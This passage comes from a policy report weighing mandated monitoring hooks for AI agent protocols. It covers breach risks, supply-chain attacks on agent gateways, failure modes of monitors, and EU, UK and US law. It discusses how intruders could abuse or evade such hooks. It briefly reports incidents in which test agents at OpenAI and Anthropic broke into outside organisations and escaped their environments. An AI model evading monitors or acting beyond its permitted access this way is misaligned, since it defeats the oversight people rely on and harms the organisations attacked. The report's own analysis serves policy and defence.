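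Because the hook watches software, the shop can test it as often as it likes. A test agent could request a $6,000 refund every morning to confirm that the spending limit works. The shop loses money if the limit fails, so it has more reason to run these tests than phone companies have to test their wiretap software.

### Passwords in the log

A monitor that copies all agent traffic will routinely copy secrets. Requests to remote MCP servers often carry credentials, and a tool call may include a contract or a customer's records. Police wiretaps also pick up secrets, such as a caller's banking instructions, but less often.

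This can go wrong without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM, the company behind an open-source AI gateway of the same name, reported a fault of this kind involving guardrails, which are checks on traffic much like interceptors. If a customer's guardrail returned the full request along with its result, the gateway could write that request to its logs, including keys in plain text. Administrators could then read the keys in spending records, and so could anyone with access to the tracing data. LiteLLM lists the duration of the fault as unknown.

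A common standard might help here by specifying which header holds the credentials, so that every hook could remove it before writing a record. Passwords inside the body are harder to find. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, requires gateways to scan tools' results for leaked passwords and personal data. But the audit records it specifies include the inputs to each call, so a password in an input could end up in the log unless the gateway removes it first.

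Ordinary wiretaps can't alter a call, but an intruder who took over a mutator could alter a refund, and the payment company would receive a valid request from the shop. Abelson and colleagues describe a similar problem with encryption. Under the method they recommend, a third party with the key to read a message can also forge one. A shop could avoid this risk by using only validators, but it would lose useful mutators such as the one that removes phone numbers.

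### The Postmark email copies

A trusted component can steal sensitive data, as users of a fake MCP server learned in September 2025. Postmark, which sends email for other businesses, says somebody impersonated it on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and built trust over 15 versions of an email tool. The next version secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September and says the exposed messages included password resets, invoices and customer data.

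The scale of the theft is uncertain. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package, while SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 a week. Neither figure is a count of users, because one user may download a package many times and some never run it. Koi, the security company that exposed the backdoor, wrote of "thousands upon thousands of stolen emails", but this is an estimate.

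The package was a tool rather than a hook, but an interceptor would be in a similar position because it would handle every message and the deployer would trust it to pass them on properly. The attacker needed to add only one line of code, and a malicious mutator might not need much more.

A hook probably wouldn't have caught the theft. The server added the hidden recipient after it received the agent's request, so a check between the agent and the server would have recorded an ordinary email. Postmark told users to look through their email logs, where the extra recipient was more likely to appear.

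### LiteLLM's two malicious releases

LiteLLM more closely resembles the software that a mandate would spread. Companies use it to reach many AI models through one interface, with budgets and logs, and it offers gateways for MCP and A2A.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they contained software designed to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms the attack and records more than 119,000 downloads.

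LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing, because PyPI runs the package library and says the first user report didn't arrive until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations. But these figures come from an AI-generated summary, which doesn't show how many of the organisations lost data.

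LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan for security weaknesses while preparing releases. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

The October attack got further. On the 21st, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company had accidentally made public in May and never revoked. The key gave access to an experimental platform for running AI agents, which held credentials with full control of LiteLLM's code.

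This time the official container images were malicious too, so choosing them no longer protected customers. The digital signature didn't help either, because it correctly showed that the release came from LiteLLM's official system.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could reach. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. The malware also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen (2026), *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. A company that routes all its agents through one gateway tends to keep its most valuable keys there.

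The October attack also tested one of Landau's recommendations for wiretap systems, that two people should approve access and use physical security tokens. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker had stolen two engineers' credentials and acted as both. Wang notes that someone with an owner's access could have removed the rule anyway.

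Neither attack depended on a flaw in MCP or A2A, and no law required anyone to install LiteLLM. A standard hook might even reduce dependence on one supplier by making gateways easier to replace. But a mandate would lead many small deployers to look for ready-made software, and many of them might choose the same free package. A law that specifies only the interface allows competing versions of the code, which gives some protection, but only if deployers use different ones.

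### Flaws in MCP servers

Ordinary mistakes could do similar damage if every product contained the same hook library. Cybopsec Research's *Secure Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes three flaws in an official MCP server for managing code that together could let an attacker run programs on the machine. Code from a protocol's own maintainers can therefore have serious faults, and developers are especially likely to copy it.

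The same draft cites audits of MCP servers in which about 38% exposed credentials in plain text and 43% were open to attacks that run an input as a command. These figures are second-hand, and the draft also gives 43% for weak authentication, a different flaw, so they are best treated as rough. One of its main complaints, about session numbers in web addresses, does not apply to the current MCP because the July release removed sessions.

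Cybopsec Research wants security controls to be "impossible to omit". Under its proposal, a gateway would check every tool call, issue a short-lived credential for it and write a record that is hard to alter. This would stop careless developers from leaving out the checks. But an intruder who controlled a gateway could interfere with every call passing through it.

### A hook that nobody manages

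Vodafone Greece had a tapping function in its switches but not the management system that would have listed authorised taps. A mandate could put many deployers in a similar position. Their software would include a hook because the law required it, but nobody would choose the checks, review the list of interceptors or read the alerts.

An intruder who reached a shop's settings could attach an interceptor and receive the agent's messages in a standard format. They could then reuse the same work against thousands of other products. An intruder with that much access could probably read the messages anyway, just as the Athens intruders could rewrite much of the switch's software. The hook would mainly save them effort and make them harder to detect, since staff who never check the list of interceptors won't notice an extra one.

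Many deployments already seem to get little attention. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version rather than one chosen in advance. Many of these installations were probably automated, so the figure isn't the share of careless companies. Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman said in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that MCP servers have wide access to company data but don't appear in companies' software inventories. Koi has an interest in companies worrying about this, but the Postmark case supports the concern.

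In Microsoft's draft, a gateway with an empty list of permitted tools allows every tool, and a scanner without its own settings uses built-in sample rules. A shop could install such a gateway, leave the defaults unchanged, and satisfy a law that required a hook while still having no limit on refunds. To apply the Athens lesson, a mandate would have to require someone to manage the hook, keep a separate list of authorised readers, and check the hook against that list.

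### Who pays when the monitor breaks?

When the monitor behind a fail-open hook breaks, the deployer keeps operating, and any harm from the unchecked actions falls on the people they affect. If the hook is fail-closed, the deployer loses business and its customers have to wait.

Suppose a company's monitor is down for 10 hours a year. Stopping the agents costs the company $500 an hour and its customers $100. Letting them run unchecked has an expected cost of $100 an hour to the company and $700 to everyone else.

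| Setting | Cost to the deployer | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | $1,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Fail-closed | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

The company would choose fail-open, although fail-closed is cheaper overall. This is the usual argument for regulation, but in other cases fail-open could easily be cheaper overall. If a hospital's agent ordered urgent medicine, stopping it might cause more harm than letting it run unchecked for an hour.

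Attackers can also cause a failure on purpose. If a hook fails open, someone who can crash the monitor can then act unchecked, and the expected harm in the table would be far too low for the hours the monitor is down. If the hook fails closed, the same person can shut down the business by crashing the monitor.

Microsoft's draft requires every component to deny requests when an error occurs. That is the safer choice for payments, but faults in record-keeping are common enough that the rule would cause significant disruption. In September 2026, a change that hid credentials in LiteLLM's records of failed requests made those records double in size with every retry. One customer's gateways ran out of memory in two waves over three days, and thousands of requests failed. The fault occurred only when two other things went wrong at the same time, which helps explain why testing missed it.

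A gateway can stop traffic even if its checks are set to fail open, because that setting doesn't help when the gateway itself has stopped. In April, several LiteLLM customers had outages because the gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds whenever it lost its database connection. Other software then treated the freeze as a crash and restarted the gateway.

Software that many companies share can also fail for all of them at once. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. *Alice and Bob Don't Live Here Anymore* (Lear, 2025) cites an estimate that this cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion in direct losses. If a law required every agent to stop when its monitoring hook failed, and most agents used the same hook library, a bad update could stop agents across the economy.

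A company can choose different settings for different actions. The shop could stop refunds when the monitor breaks but let the agent keep looking up orders. A rule that sets the failure mode by type of action would be harder to write than a single default, but it would avoid much of the downside.

### Ten breaches a year or a thousand at once

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 deployers each keep their own records, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, 10 are exposed a year:

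1,000 × 0.01 = 10

Now suppose they all send their records through one central access point with better security. Its yearly chance of a breach is 0.5%, but a breach exposes everyone:

1,000 × 0.005 = 5

The central access point halves the average to five exposed deployers a year, but it exposes none in 199 years out of 200 and all 1,000 in the other year. With separate records, the number exposed would be between 4 and 16 in about 96% of years, if the breaches are independent.

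Another arrangement has ten access points, each serving 100 deployers and each with a 0.5% chance of a breach. In yet another, the deployers keep separate records but share a hook library, which has a 0.2% yearly chance of a malicious release that reaches 450 of them.

| Arrangement | Average number exposed a year | Most exposed by one break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | 10 | 1 |
| One central access point | 5 | 1,000 |
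| Ten access points | 5 | 100 |
| Separate records with a shared library | About 10.9 | 450 |

The shared library barely changes the average, but it means a single breach could hit hundreds of deployers. Keeping deployers' records separate therefore doesn't remove the danger of a single failure if they all run the same code.

Averages are misleading partly because a breach may cost each company more when all are breached at once. Specialists who investigate break-ins can't help 1,000 companies in the same week, and thieves could combine the records to track a customer across shops. Let C be the cost of a breach that hits one company alone, and suppose a joint breach costs each company k times as much. Breaches would then cost an average of 10C a year with separate records and 5kC with a central access point, so the central access point is worse if k is more than 2.

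In some cases k might be less than 1, since one investigation and one repair could serve every company. A small deployer with poor security might also do better with a specialist. But the 0.5% chance would probably rise, because attackers would put far more effort into an access point to 1,000 companies than into a single company. If that effort raised the chance to 1%, the central access point would lose its advantage even on average.

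The problem would be slow to show up in practice. The central access point would have about a 90% chance of going 20 years without a breach. In that case, its operator could truthfully claim a perfect record, while the separate deployers would have had about 200 breaches in total.

If the access point can block or rewrite messages as well as copy them, an intruder could also stop or redirect the agents of all 1,000 companies at once.

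### The "Keys Under Doormats" argument

In 2015, Abelson, Landau, Blaze and 12 other computer scientists and security experts made the best-known case against built-in access. They were responding to American and British officials who wanted companies to make encrypted messages readable on request. The three general problems they identified apply to agent hooks to different degrees.

One objection is that access to encrypted messages would undo good practices such as forward secrecy, because somebody would have to keep keys that unlock old messages. A hook in the shop's own software avoids this problem by reading messages before they are encrypted. A gateway that relied on stored keys would still have the problem, and the banks' TLS proposal met the same objection.

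Another problem is complexity, which had also worried the IETF in 2000. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the access. This concern applies well to agent protocols. The paper acknowledges that many companies already keep spare keys to their own encrypted devices, but warns that such an arrangement is hard to extend globally. A business that runs its own gateway is in the same position as those companies, but a law covering every agent product would face the problems of a global arrangement.

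The last problem is that whoever holds the keys to everything becomes worth attacking. Security engineers would normally keep those keys offline or split them among several people, but that is too slow for the access police want. A hook that checks every tool call has even less time, so its credentials have to stay online. The paper gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, which many federal agencies relied on. They lost sensitive data because its security was poor.

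Abelson and colleagues say their analysis also covers access to unencrypted data. A regulator's live feed from thousands of gateways would therefore face the same objection, even if it never held an encryption key.

They also asked anyone proposing such a law to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that others could look for flaws. Supporters of agent hooks are in a better position to do this than the police were, because the interceptor draft is public.

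The historical evidence is less one-sided than the paper suggests. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Monteiro (2026) notes in *Security Is Not Enough* that nobody found a flaw in the chip that exposed encrypted data. Opposition centred on the harm to innovation and trade. The flaw that made front-page news let users defeat the government's access, much as an agent might bypass a hook. But the government abandoned the chip, so the lack of a known data-exposing flaw is weak evidence of what would have happened in wide use.

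### Are unmonitored agents a shared weakness too?

Supporters of a mandate can reply that leaving agents unmonitored is also dangerous. Many companies use the same few models, so a fault in one model could cause the same harmful action at thousands of companies. Without comparable records, each company might treat its own case as a local mistake.

Lear makes a general version of this argument about lawful access. He compares the expected loss from having an access mechanism with the expected loss from not having one. If event i has probability Pᵢ and would cost Lᵢ, the expected loss is

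EL = Σ PᵢLᵢ.

By the same reasoning, the earlier formulas for monitors and wiretaps combine into one test. A monitor is worth having when

Δp × (D + E) > c + (b′L′ − bL).

The left side is the expected loss from accidents that the monitor prevents. The right side is the monitor's yearly cost plus the expected loss from break-ins that its hook adds.

In the earlier example, the monitor prevented $4,500 of expected losses a year and cost $2,000. It would still be worth buying if the hook added less than $2,500 a year to expected losses from break-ins. With a 5% yearly chance of a break-in, that limit is reached when the hook adds $50,000 to the loss from each one. A shop that keeps a few weeks of redacted records might stay below this, but one that stores every password its agents use might not.

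Lear also distinguishes access at the user's own device from access through a central system. A flaw in a device's access mechanism adds one weakness to the many the device already has, whereas a central system is a valuable target in itself. This favours hooks that each deployer controls. Lear is less convincing on Salt Typhoon. He cites estimates of up to $15 billion in losses in one year and suggests that the cost could be spread over the two decades in which wiretap systems had existed. That would average $750 million a year, but the average hides how much damage happened at once.

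He lists nine research papers since 2014 that propose ways to make official access safer, such as dividing responsibility among several agencies or keeping a public audit trail that doesn't reveal the investigations. He takes no position on how good the methods are, and says governments haven't adopted any of them. The proposals count against the claim that safe access is impossible in principle, but thousands of ordinary companies might not be able to run such a system well.

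The attacks on agent software only partly back up the supporters' reply. They show that companies often don't know what their agents' tools are doing. But a hook on MCP messages would have missed the hidden email copies. It would also have missed the LiteLLM thefts, because the malware sent the stolen data over its own connection. An inventory of installed packages and a monitor on outgoing network traffic would have been more useful in all three cases. The better evidence for hooks comes from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the agents themselves took the harmful actions.

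Even a perfectly secure hook would leave some objections unanswered, because a regulator with access to the shop's gateway could still read every customer's complaint. Monteiro argues that privacy involves more than keeping intruders out. Apple once planned to scan photos on its customers' phones for child abuse material, and he finds that the main objections to the plan make sense only if people have an interest in not being searched at all.

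## What does the law already require, and who may read the traffic?

The EU will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Britain and the United States rely mostly on voluntary standards and older laws on privacy and record-keeping. An American shop can probably monitor its own agents legally, but an outside company that uses their traffic for its own purposes may be sued under wiretap law. A law that made companies search customers' messages for the police would raise a constitutional problem that a logging requirement mostly avoids.

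### Logging under the EU AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices (Annex I). A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens its job applicants would be.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records should help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Like CALEA, Article 12 requires a capability and leaves most of the design to industry. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, where the log must include the times of each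 use and the people who verified the result. Two suppliers of hiring agents could therefore both comply and still produce logs that an auditor would struggle to compare.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it |
| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
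| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that a deployer with reason to think the system is creating a serious risk must suspend it and tell both the developer and the authorities. So the shop needs a way to stop its hiring agent, but these articles don't require it to check each action beforehand. Deployers' duty to keep logs covers only those "under their control", so if the hiring agent delegates a background check to another company's agent over A2A, the shop has to keep only its own side of the exchange.

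None of this requires a hook in MCP or A2A. The hiring agent's developer could do the logging inside the host, which would also capture shell commands and browser actions that a protocol hook misses. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from a person who didn't really exercise oversight. This is a demanding interpretation of a rule that nobody has yet enforced. But if regulators accept it, a company could install a perfect protocol hook and still break Article 12.

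The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the regulation also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models.

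### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including the ones most agents run on. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. When these powers took effect, the AI Office had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. That unit could hardly read live traffic from thousands of deployers, even if a law gave it access.

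The Commission began by sending written questions to AI companies, and had sent them to more than 30 by early September, MLex (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's requests to AI companies cover security, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. One of the security questions is whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

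*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also wants to know whether the agents broke into any organisations based in the EU.

Lawmakers learned about these incidents without a protocol hook, but they depended on the companies to disclose them. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Parliament had learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog". A duty to report incidents would address that complaint more directly than a duty to install hooks.

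### Does the Act cover internal tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the break-ins happened, so they have a fairly strong defence, though there are at least three ways to overcome it.

The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds some support for this in the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". That wording does not easily cover a test that an American company runs in America, though Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the company's European staff use the system's output. Pistillo also accepts that testing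 a model before a company starts using it internally is probably exempt.

Another argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks Hugging Face is operating in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act shouldn't create "a regulatory black hole" when an agent escapes. The difficulty with this argument is that neither company meant to run a real-world test.

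The remaining argument relies on the duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. According to the Act's code of practice, this duty covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems to be the Commission's best argument for a model that the company later released, though it's much weaker for a research model that was never released.

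The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that this wasn't enough for legal certainty and that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption proved broad. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the problem by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. A hook mandate could likewise state whether it covers internal tests.

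### The UK and US approaches

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has encouraged monitoring without requiring it. Its January 2026 report on agents lists "agentic controls" among the promising areas for innovation, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says these include monitoring, auditing, permissions and authentication. The ICO offers developers advice and a supervised setting for testing products. It is also writing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which could eventually specify in more detail what companies should record.

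In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three areas of work: voluntary industry standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST asked companies about threats to agents and published a concept paper on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. Open questions include how to log an agent's actions and how to revoke its access halfway through a task.

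The article also reports that NIST was interested in MCP and similar protocols as places to build in security and identity controls. This is perhaps the closest any US agency has come to the idea of a protocol hook, but companies do not have to adopt the result. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require NIST to publish standards for monitoring agents, but most organisations would not have to follow them.

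Voluntary standards can still have legal consequences. National Law Review notes that Colorado's AI law refers to NIST's earlier risk framework, which was voluntary, and predicts that lawyers will cite the new standards when arguing that a company was negligent. If a NIST standard recommended interceptors, a shop without them might have trouble explaining a bad refund in court.

Financial companies already have to keep many of their records, whatever technology produces them. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) say in the podcast *AI compliance* that a chatbot's conversations with the public clearly count as communications under the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. It is much less clear when an agent's internal work counts as a record. Some firms therefore keep that work for longer in their ordinary office software, in case a regulator later asks for it. They might welcome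 a rule that specified which tool calls to keep.

### Could CALEA reach agent traffic?

CALEA probably covers the internet connection that carries an agent's messages but not the agent, the gateway or the tools. With a court order, police can have a broadband company copy the shop's traffic. But requests to remote MCP servers are normally encrypted, and the carrier doesn't have to decrypt messages that its customer encrypted. Police might learn that the shop contacted a payment company at 10:42, but they wouldn't get the amount of the refund or the name of the tool.

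The shop's gateway and the payment company's server probably fall under CALEA's exemption for information services. The FCC could try to extend the law, as it did with broadband, but it would have to show that agents' messages replace a substantial portion of local telephone service. It might be able to argue this if agents one day handled most of the calls that businesses now make to each other. The argument would be weak for refunds and database searches, so a mandate on agent protocols would almost certainly need a new law.

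Police can more simply get a legal order for the shop's own records. US communications law lets companies hand over data under proper legal process, and in emergencies where someone faces death or serious injury (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). A law requiring the shop to keep a record of every tool call would therefore give police more to ask for, even if only the shop could read the hook. Lawmakers who want a hook that only the deployer can read need to decide what should happen to its logs if police get a warrant.

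### May a deployer monitor its own agents?

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act restricts capturing a communication in transit, while the Stored Communications Act restricts access to it once it is stored. MCP's interceptors work on messages in transit, the kind the Wiretap Act covers.

The shop can probably check its own refund calls legally. The Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, and the shop is a party to messages between its agent and the payment company. De Mello Barreto lists further exceptions, including monitoring in the ordinary course of business and to protect a provider's rights and property. Cases involving other people's words are harder. For example, a customer's complaint might quote a message from a neighbour who has never dealt with the shop, and the agent might copy that message into a tool call.

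The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that prefers technical standards to prescriptive mandates, described the legal uncertainty in comments to NIST. The inputs to a tool call might count as the content of a communication under one part of the law and as technical data under another. The person whose privacy is at stake may be neither the user nor the deployer. If courts treated tool calls as communications that a monitor "intercepts", companies might switch off useful security checks.

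ICLE argues that this uncertainty works like an extra cost. In the earlier example, a deployer bought a monitor if its yearly cost c was less than Δp × D, the expected loss it saved the deployer. Let g be the expected yearly cost of legal advice, special storage and possible lawsuits. The deployer now buys the monitor only if

c + g < Δp × D.

Suppose a monitor costs $300 a year and would save the shop $500. The shop would buy it, unless monitoring also added $250 a year in legal costs, bringing the total to $550. A clear rule that cut the legal costs below $200 would make the monitor worth buying without a mandate. A mandate that left the law unclear would force the shop to buy the monitor and bear the legal risk too.

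The argument makes sense, but ICLE's evidence is mostly indirect. For example, it cites a study that found European privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store. That suggests compliance can be expensive, but it doesn't show that companies monitor their agents less. The financial firms in Diana and colleagues' podcast reacted to unclear rules by keeping more data.

A company can face regulatory action for monitoring too little or for storing too much data. ICLE points out that the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards. The commission also ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data it no longer needed for its business.

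### What recent lawsuits say about consent

*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, October 2026) describes three suits over AI products that listen to or read people's conversations. The suits involve human communications, and the product details below are the plaintiffs' allegations, so the cases can't settle how courts would treat tool calls.

| Case | What the plaintiff alleges | Why it matters for a hook |
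|---|---|---|
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | A voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant, took the caller's card details, and kept the conversation to improve its models | A monitoring supplier may count as an outsider if it uses traffic for its own purposes |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | A notetaker recorded online meetings without appearing in them, and notices to other participants were optional | One user's consent may not cover everyone else |
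| *Thele v. Google* | Google turned on AI features that could read private messages by default | A plaintiff may have to show what the AI read and what harm it caused |

The caller in *Thompson* was told that the call would be recorded. She argues that she wasn't told another company would receive the conversation and use it for training, and she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence. California restricts both unauthorised interception and the recording of confidential conversations without everyone's consent. If her argument succeeds, the shop would be safer with a supplier that only checks refunds than with one that also trains models on customers' complaints.

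Federal law allows a communication to be intercepted with one party's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff in the Granola case argues that the company's alleged breaches of California law and other laws trigger this exception, so the consent of the customer who turned the software on doesn't protect the company. If courts accept this argument, a company that has one party's consent but breaks a state rule could face both federal and state claims.

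Google had the best early result when a court dismissed the *Thele* complaint in July 2026. The plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had accessed, but they have since filed an amended complaint. A hook that keeps detailed logs could make it harder to defend a case on that ground, since the logs would show exactly what the monitor read.

### Data protection limits on keeping content

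The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to secure personal data, collect no more of it than they need, and delete it when they no longer need it. A complete record of tool calls helps companies secure the data but may breach the rules on collection and deletion.

Network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, according to European regulators' guidance. But ICLE notes that a company relying on this reason must first document a three-step test that weighs its interest against the rights of the people affected. A regulator may still disagree with the company's assessment. France's privacy regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its monitoring of workers, although a court later reduced the penalty.

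The EU's ePrivacy Directive restricts storing or reading information on people's devices. ICLE thinks it might require consent for hooks that record an agent's tool calls on a user's own computer, unless the recording is strictly necessary for security. Nobody has settled what "strictly necessary" covers.

Britain's ICO has a similar concern, according to the law firm Wiggin: that agents will collect and keep information "just because it might be useful in the future". A shop that stored every customer's complaint for years in case an auditor wanted it would be open to the same criticism.

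The AI Act partly addresses this conflict by requiring logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. Under that exception, metadata is easier to keep than content, because a record that the hiring agent called a tool at a certain time reveals much less than a copy of an applicant's CV. ICLE also treats tool-call metadata, error codes and authentication tokens as low privacy risks. Tokens are a poor choice for that list, because someone who steals a working token may be able to act as the agent.

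### A duty to report and a duty to search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. But if the government puts enough pressure on the company to search, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state. The search must then meet constitutional standards, which often require a warrant.

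De Mello Barreto illustrates this with the law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report any they find but don't have to look for it. Federal appeals courts have upheld the law for that reason. In *United States v. Rosenow*, one court explained that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies were free not to search their users' data.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is a precedent for a duty to keep records. It makes banks record customers' identities and transactions and report the larger transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because it covered specific types of transaction, had a clear link to law enforcement, and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process.

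Records of what agents do might get more protection than bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited police access to the location data that phone companies hold. Courts have since considered how revealing the data is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether its collection is automatic and hard to avoid. De Mello Barreto thinks the last factor is the weakest for chatbots, because people choose what to type. That factor looks stronger for agents, because one request to organise a holiday could produce hundreds of tool calls that the user never wrote or read, and a mandatory hook would record them all automatically.

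| What a law might require of the shop | Closest precedent | Likely constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents that it discovers | Reports of child sexual abuse material | Low |
| Record its agents' payments for six months | Bank Secrecy Act | Fairly low |
| Check its own agent's refunds against a limit | Ordinary business regulation | Low if the results stay with the shop |
| Scan customers' messages for crimes and report them to the police | A mandated search, which *Rosenow* distinguished from reporting | High |
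| Send all its traffic to an agency | None close, since a telephone tap needs an order for each target | Very high |

Under the low-risk options, a company that only has to report what it finds may decide not to look. Requiring a hook without requiring the company to read its output would still allow this. Requiring the shop to check its agent's actions would avoid much of the problem, since enforcing a spending limit doesn't involve searching a customer's messages for evidence. Problems would arise if the law also required the shop to report every blocked refund to the police in case the customer had committed fraud.

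### Where a hook mandate would overlap with these rules

| Existing rule | Where a hook mandate would repeat it | What it could add | Where the two could conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs and human oversight | A common format, and checks before each action | Little, if both accept the same log |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Monitoring of how people use models | Records of individual actions | Internal tests, if the two laws draw the line in different places |
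| US financial record-keeping | Chatbot conversations with customers | Clear rules on agents' internal actions | Different retention periods for the same log |
| Wiretap laws | None | A clear permission to monitor | State laws that require everyone's consent |
| GDPR | Security of personal data | A clear legal reason to keep certain records | Long storage of message content |

The largest gap in existing logging requirements is for ordinary agents. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't require logging for the shop's refund agent, and United States law probably wouldn't either unless an industry rule applied. A mandate would also cost the most in total for ordinary agents, because there are so many of them.

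A mandate could also remove some of the contradictions. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data when EU or national law requires it to, so a specific duty to record refunds would give the shop a firmer legal basis than its own judgment about security. The law imposing that duty would still have to be proportionate. In the United States, Congress could state that running a required check isn't unlawful interception and decide whether that protection overrides stricter state laws. A general mandate to monitor agents would do neither, and the shop would still have to guess how much of a customer's message it was allowed to keep.

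## Which kinds of mandate offer the best trade between oversight and risk?

Requiring companies to keep adequate records by whatever means they choose probably offers the best trade for most companies today, as long as some of those records come from outside the agent's own software. A required hook under the deployer's control may be worth its extra cost and risk for agents that can do serious harm, though the standard for it is unfinished. Letting a regulator order copies of particular records adds a modest risk to either option. Live remote access adds by far the most risk, because one break-in could reach many companies.

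### Five options compared

| Option | Who holds the data | What a breach would expose | Harms it would help detect | Cost to small developers and open projects | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | Any company that chooses to keep it | Whatever that company kept | Mostly those that cost the deployer money | None | Contracts, and lawsuits after harm |
| Adequate records by any means | The deployer or its supplier | One deployer's records | Those that someone already suspects | Low if their software keeps logs already | Inspections, and fines for missing records |
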